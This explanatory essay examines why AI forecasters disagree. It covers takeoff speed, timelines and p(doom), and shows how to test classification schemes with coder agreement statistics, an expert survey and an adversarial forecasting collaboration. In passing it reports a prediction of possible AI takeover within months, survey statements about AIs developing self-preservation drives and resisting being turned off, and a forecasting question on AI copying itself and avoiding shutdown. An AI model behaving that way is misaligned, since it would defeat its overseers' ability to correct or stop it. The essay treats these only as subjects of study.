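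Cotra asks a more precise question. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, will those fields then make each year? People who expect a fast takeoff think that after some months of purely digital improvement, AI will make centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. People who expect a "slow takeoff" still think the world will be unrecognizable within years. Many skeptics think those fields will make only a little more than one year of progress per year.

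She thinks this quantity explains much of the disagreement about policy. If a six-month lead in AI can become a lead of centuries in weapons, slowing down to keep control is worth a lot. Eight positions can't prove much, but the table fits her argument. Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Amodei all want AI companies to slow down or stop, and nobody in the table with a slow forecast asks for that.

Cotra also expects people who predict a slower takeoff to predict later dates, which may be why the late and fast box is empty. Kurzweil is an exception. A smooth takeoff can also be fast. Christiano was for years the best-known advocate of a slow, continuous takeoff. By November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover in six to twelve months, and calling for a pause.

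### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have been the most explicit about what would prove them wrong. They say their view will have failed if people develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That is the earliest of these tests, but someone would have to decide what counts as "fairly general" and whether an assistant that books nine flights out of ten would pass.

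Kokotajlo has already changed his mind in public, so we know what sort of evidence persuades him. METR's report on Anthropic is now the strongest single piece of evidence for his forecast. The forecast would weaken if METR or anyone else found that AI had caused little of the acceleration. The clearest test is whether a superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, but a miss won't count against him if companies deliberately slow down, as he wants them to.

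Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak gives a measurable threshold. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his four main arguments from September, one of which was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. After METR's report, he accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but attributed much of that to its catching up with rivals. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but spending also pays for staff, data and experiments, so this explanation is still possible. Naam's reply would be more convincing if he had said in September what kind of acceleration would count against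 his view.

Amodei has accepted the general principle. Lawfare quotes him as saying that an honest search for evidence of danger must be able to turn up "evidence of a lack of danger". He has not said what finding would convince Anthropic to stop.

His company has a numerical threshold for a related question. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's report, thinks it already has, so even a numerical test can leave considerable room for judgment.

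In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If he loses, he will have been wrong about 2029, but he could still defend 2045 as his date for the singularity.

For Yudkowsky, LeCun and Gebru the entry is "not stated", but a reader can infer from their arguments what would count against them. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to a larger one, so a long run of shrinking gains from AI that does its own research would be evidence against it. A language model that learned and planned as well as a person, without the new design LeCun wants, would refute his main technical claim. Gebru's complaint is mostly about systems already in use, so independent auditors with access to them could start testing it now.

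## Testing a scheme with surveys and repeat coding

A second person might well have filled in several boxes in the table of eight positions differently, such as by writing "fast" instead of "not stated" for the speed Amodei expects. If careful people often classify the same writer differently, we learn more about the people using the scheme than about the writers.

A good scheme should lead different people to classify the same views the same way, and its groups should match how opinions actually go together. A scheme can do one without the other. Sorting futurists by the first letter of their surnames would produce almost perfect agreement among the people doing the sorting, but the groups would not predict views on takeoff. A scheme can also capture a real division among experts but be of little use because it defines the division so loosely that people draw the line in different places.

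### Do two coders agree?

Researchers check agreement by giving the same texts to two people, called coders, who work separately from the same instructions. For example, two coders might read 50 essays and record whether each author expects a fast takeoff, expects a slow one, or doesn't say.

| | Coder B: slow | Coder B: fast | Coder B: not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: slow** | 22 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
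| **Coder A: fast** | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| **Coder A: not stated** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The coders agree about 35 essays (22 + 7 + 6), or 70 percent. This overstates how well they agree, because they would have agreed about some essays by chance. Coder A labels 50 percent of the essays "slow" and coder B labels 60 percent "slow", so if both assigned labels at random at these rates, they would both choose "slow" for 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of the essays. They would both choose "fast" for 6 percent and "not stated" for 4 percent, so the total chance agreement is 40 percent.

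Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. How high it needs to be depends on the purpose. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough for a rough estimate of how many essays predict a fast takeoff, but it would be a poor basis for classifying any particular author's views.

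How coders disagree is often more useful to know than how much they disagree. When they agree well on most axes but badly on one, that axis's definition is usually vague or combines two questions. In six of the 15 disputed essays, coder A said "fast" and coder B said "slow", which could happen if A was going by the calendar while B was looking for a sudden jump. In another eight, they disagreed about whether the author said anything on the subject, so they also need a rule about how much they may infer.

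Suppose the coders decide to measure speed in calendar time, and coder B changes all six essays to "fast". Agreement rises to 82 percent and kappa to about 0.71. The coders should then test the new rule on essays they haven't read, because they wrote it to fit these.

Kappa can also be low when the definition is sound but most authors fall into one category. If each coder calls 45 of the 50 authors "worried", chance agreement is already 82 percent. If the coders agreed on 44 authors, or 88 percent, kappa would be only 0.33. They need a sample with more unworried authors.

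Coding by hand is slow, so some researchers now use language models. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used them to code what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI. The September 2026 revision covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks, along with the premises behind them, and labeled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about its subject.

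The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same subject and checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, in which case the pair didn't count as a disagreement. All three models' classifications matched for 86 percent of the pairs about existential risk, 76 percent about employment, and 73 percent about human relationships.

These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, but we can estimate kappa from the final results, which counted 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk, 37 percent on employment and 26 percent on relationships as disagreements. If DeepSeek and Claude each found disagreements at about those rates, and GPT-4.1 gave the same answer whenever they agreed, kappa is about 0.54 for existential risk, 0.48 for employment and 0.30 for relationships. The last figure is low, although the raw agreement looked respectable.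 Arguments about relationships often depend on what counts as a genuine relationship, and unsettled definitions like that make coders disagree.

Truong and colleagues also had two doctoral students extract arguments from 30 of the summaries and then review what the models had extracted. In November 2025, 11 of the 109 arguments left at least one student only partly satisfied. When they reviewed a new version in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This is encouraging, but the new arguments came from the same 30 summaries, and accepting a plausible reading is easier than arriving at it independently. The students also didn't check the models' later judgments about who disagreed with whom.

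### Do beliefs come in two bundles?

To test whether a scheme's groups match the opinions people tend to hold together, researchers have to ask many people the same questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI researchers and engineers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

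Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had chosen the statements by having a language model pick out the main objections in 42 interviews with AI experts. The table paraphrases each statement and gives the share of respondents who agreed with it, followed by the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
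|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
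| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concluded that experts cluster into two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think it won't have its own goals, we can always turn it off, and people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect it to try to preserve itself and want researchers to be concerned.

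The main evidence is a diagram of five of the statements and the date by which respondents *wanted* AGI. Field connected two items if their correlation was at least 0.25 and the p-value was below 0.05, meaning that unrelated answers would produce a correlation that strong less than one time in twenty. A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If two yes-or-no questions each split people evenly, knowing a person's answer to one would let someone guess the other correctly 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Field also picked these five statements because their correlations were the strongest, which makes the diagram tidier than the full set of answers. He left out the statement about AI welfare, which had little connection with the others.

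A more serious problem is that statements can form two clusters even when the people answering them don't. In a survey about height, for example, people who hit their heads on doorways would also tend to reach high shelves, and people who need a stool would also tend to find their trousers too long. A diagram of the positive correlations would show two clusters of statements, but most people are of middling height and belong to neither. Field's tool statements and agent statements could likewise be opposite ends of one scale. His paper and its appendix report correlations between pairs of answers but no formal cluster analysis of the respondents, which might have settled the question.

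At least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with part of each worldview, since 43 percent thought people overstate catastrophic risks and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them. These opinions are consistent, because someone can think the risk is 2 percent rather than 20 percent and still want researchers to work on it.

The link with desired dates is clearer. Field asked when we should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to as fast as possible. People who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. These dates are policy preferences, though, and a person can expect AGI in 2029 and wish nobody would ever build it. As we would expect, people who think AI is controllable are less inclined to delay AGI, but the result doesn't show when either group thinks it will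 come.

The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and he notes that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship program where he did the study. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. If one of them had changed one answer by one point, that average would have moved by 0.14. The averages therefore describe a few colleagues more than they describe safety researchers in general.

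Field also found that many experts knew little about safety research, which he suggested might explain some of their skepticism. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

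But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. Field had respondents read a short passage and rate the statements again, and their answers hardly changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

### What remains after eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a much stronger one. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptical of the danger. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended the experts in the concerned group. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant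 spent 31. Each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate among skeptics rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Among concerned participants it fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI received from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

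Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain these skeptics' views, though it could explain the views of some of Field's respondents, who had spent far less time on the subject. It is also not unusual for such exercises to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34 percent said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to count as either.

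Despite their different headline numbers, the groups gave similar forecasts on some questions. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

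Forecasts for 2100 divide these people into two camps whose medians differ by a factor of more than 160, but their answers to the thousand-year question are close. They disagree mostly about what happens between the arrival of very capable AI and its taking charge. Someone classifying their views by only a date for AGI and a p(doom) would therefore miss the main reason their p(doom) differs.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

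The expected change is small partly because a consistent forecaster can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. Suppose a concerned person's estimate is 25 percent, and they see a 20 percent chance of a reassuring event. If it happened, their estimate would drop to 6.2 percent, and if it didn't, it would rise to 29.7 percent. The average of those two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 25 percent, the same as their starting estimate.

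The two groups also differed in which questions were most informative. For the concerned group, these were mostly about alignment and alignment research, and for the skeptics, mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore calm the concerned group without much affecting the skeptics, which would be odd if both were answering the same question.

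### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Truong and colleagues had the models trace each disagreement on the podcast to its roots, the disagreements that don't depend on any other. The table shows what kinds of claims the roots were about. The "expected" columns give the share each kind would have if disagreements arose in proportion to how often speakers made such claims.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: expected | Employment: roots | Employment: expected |
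|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| What is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Speakers often mentioned facts about the past and present, but those facts were seldom the underlying source of their disagreements. They disagreed much more about how AI works and what it will do. Disagreements about values were also less common than expected.

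For example, the models found seven disagreements between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives catastrophe a 99 percent chance. Three were root disagreements: whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether countermeasures to earlier technologies are a useful precedent when a single failure might be final. The other four all depended on the first, including one about LeCun's claim that AI will become safer through steady improvement, as jet engines did. The two men agreed that extinction would be terrible.

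The debate about relationships was different. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI could reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this, but he thought real human company was better. Better measurements of loneliness wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Disagreements about values made up 33 percent of the total in this debate, against an expected 26 percent, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

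Truong and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's study as independent evidence that values aren't the main source of conflict over AI. The two studies agree, but the institute asked its participants for forecasts, so they were most likely to disagree about forecasts. The podcast is also biased because one host chose the guests. Larry Page's quarrel with Musk over digital life was about values, and a podcast with more guests like Page would have more such arguments. Speakers also left 42.5 percent of the value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them.

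Both studies suggest that people disagree about whether the past is a good guide to AI. The institute's skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. On the podcast, optimists about jobs expected new jobs to replace old ones, as had happened before, while some pessimists thought this would stop once machines could do intellectual work.

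*Making AI Inevitable* reached a similar conclusion by reading the main authors instead of surveying anyone. It argues that three questions separate those who expect AI to transform society from the skeptics:

- Can anything that isn't biological be intelligent, and could we recognize it if it were?
- Over how long a period can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady pace, or stagnate?

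The last answer depends on whether people can invent ways around bottlenecks faster than the bottlenecks multiply. If they can, each innovation makes the next easier and we get something like a singularity. If they can't, progress stagnates. The paper also separates people who think a transformation is inevitable from those who think it is only likely. A profile records this as a difference in probability.

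The institute's skeptics don't fit well in either camp. They were nearly certain that very capable AI would arrive this century, so they had no general objection to machine intelligence. Their median date of 2450 reflects their view that power changes hands slowly. They were also willing to forecast a thousand years ahead, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the paper's skeptics, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

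*Making AI Inevitable* claims that no answer to its three questions can be scientifically proven. That seems too strong for the question about innovation. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that use would level off at around 72 percent. Use in the United States has since passed 90 percent, so his forecast was wrong. The paper also cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence for bottlenecks. Neither result settles what AI will do, but a well-reasoned answer should take both into account.

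### One scale of worry and several separate questions

This evidence fits a mixture better than either two camps or a set of unrelated axes. Field's correlations suggest a broad scale of worry, since people who think AI is controllable also tend to think the danger is exaggerated and to want AGI sooner. But none of the four studies shows that people bunch at the two ends. Field didn't test for it, and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited its two groups because they disagreed. Truong and colleagues compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and left out the neutral ones, about a fifth of the total. *Making AI Inevitable* defined its camps before discussing who belonged in them.

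Views also vary widely within each supposed camp. The podcast guests gave 38 different causal stories for optimism about existential risk and 32 for pessimism. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence soon, while others argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. A breakthrough in AI would weaken the first argument but not the second. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise reports that members of the same group disagreed about which dangers were most likely.

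Some people are optimistic about one danger and pessimistic about another. In 174 of the 1,047 podcast conclusions that covered more than one subject, the attitude differed between subjects. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for instance, said that today's risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from AI being too capable. The models classed this as optimism about existential risk and pessimism about reliability. A single scale of worry would make Levine look undecided by putting him somewhere in the middle.

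A better survey would draw a large random sample, ask separately about dates, speed, control, outcomes and policy, and check whether the respondents form separate groups. Splitting an axis in two does little harm only if few people fall between the groups.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that two questions measure the same belief. Height and weight are correlated, but a diet changes only weight. Suppose 100 people say whether they expect AGI by 2035 and whether they think AGI would probably be catastrophic. Forty say yes to both, forty say no to both, and ten give each of the two mixed answers. The correlation is 0.6, far above Field's threshold, yet a fifth of the people gave mixed answers. If AI progress then stalled for five years, many of the 50 who expected AGI by 2035 would stop expecting it that soon, but they would have little reason to change their minds about whether it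 would be catastrophic.

The two answers might be correlated for several reasons. A near date can make people take the danger more seriously, or people may pick up both opinions from the same friends. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thought this was mostly because people trust their peers' reasoning. Whatever the cause, opinions that spread together will be correlated even if neither supports the other. A survey could also create a correlation by recruiting from two places where people differ on many questions, such as a safety fellowship and a commercial conference.

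Such correlations can also disappear. People who expected a smooth takeoff used to expect a slower one too, so a classifier might reasonably have merged smoothness and speed into one axis. Christiano's views of November 2026 would not have fit on that axis.
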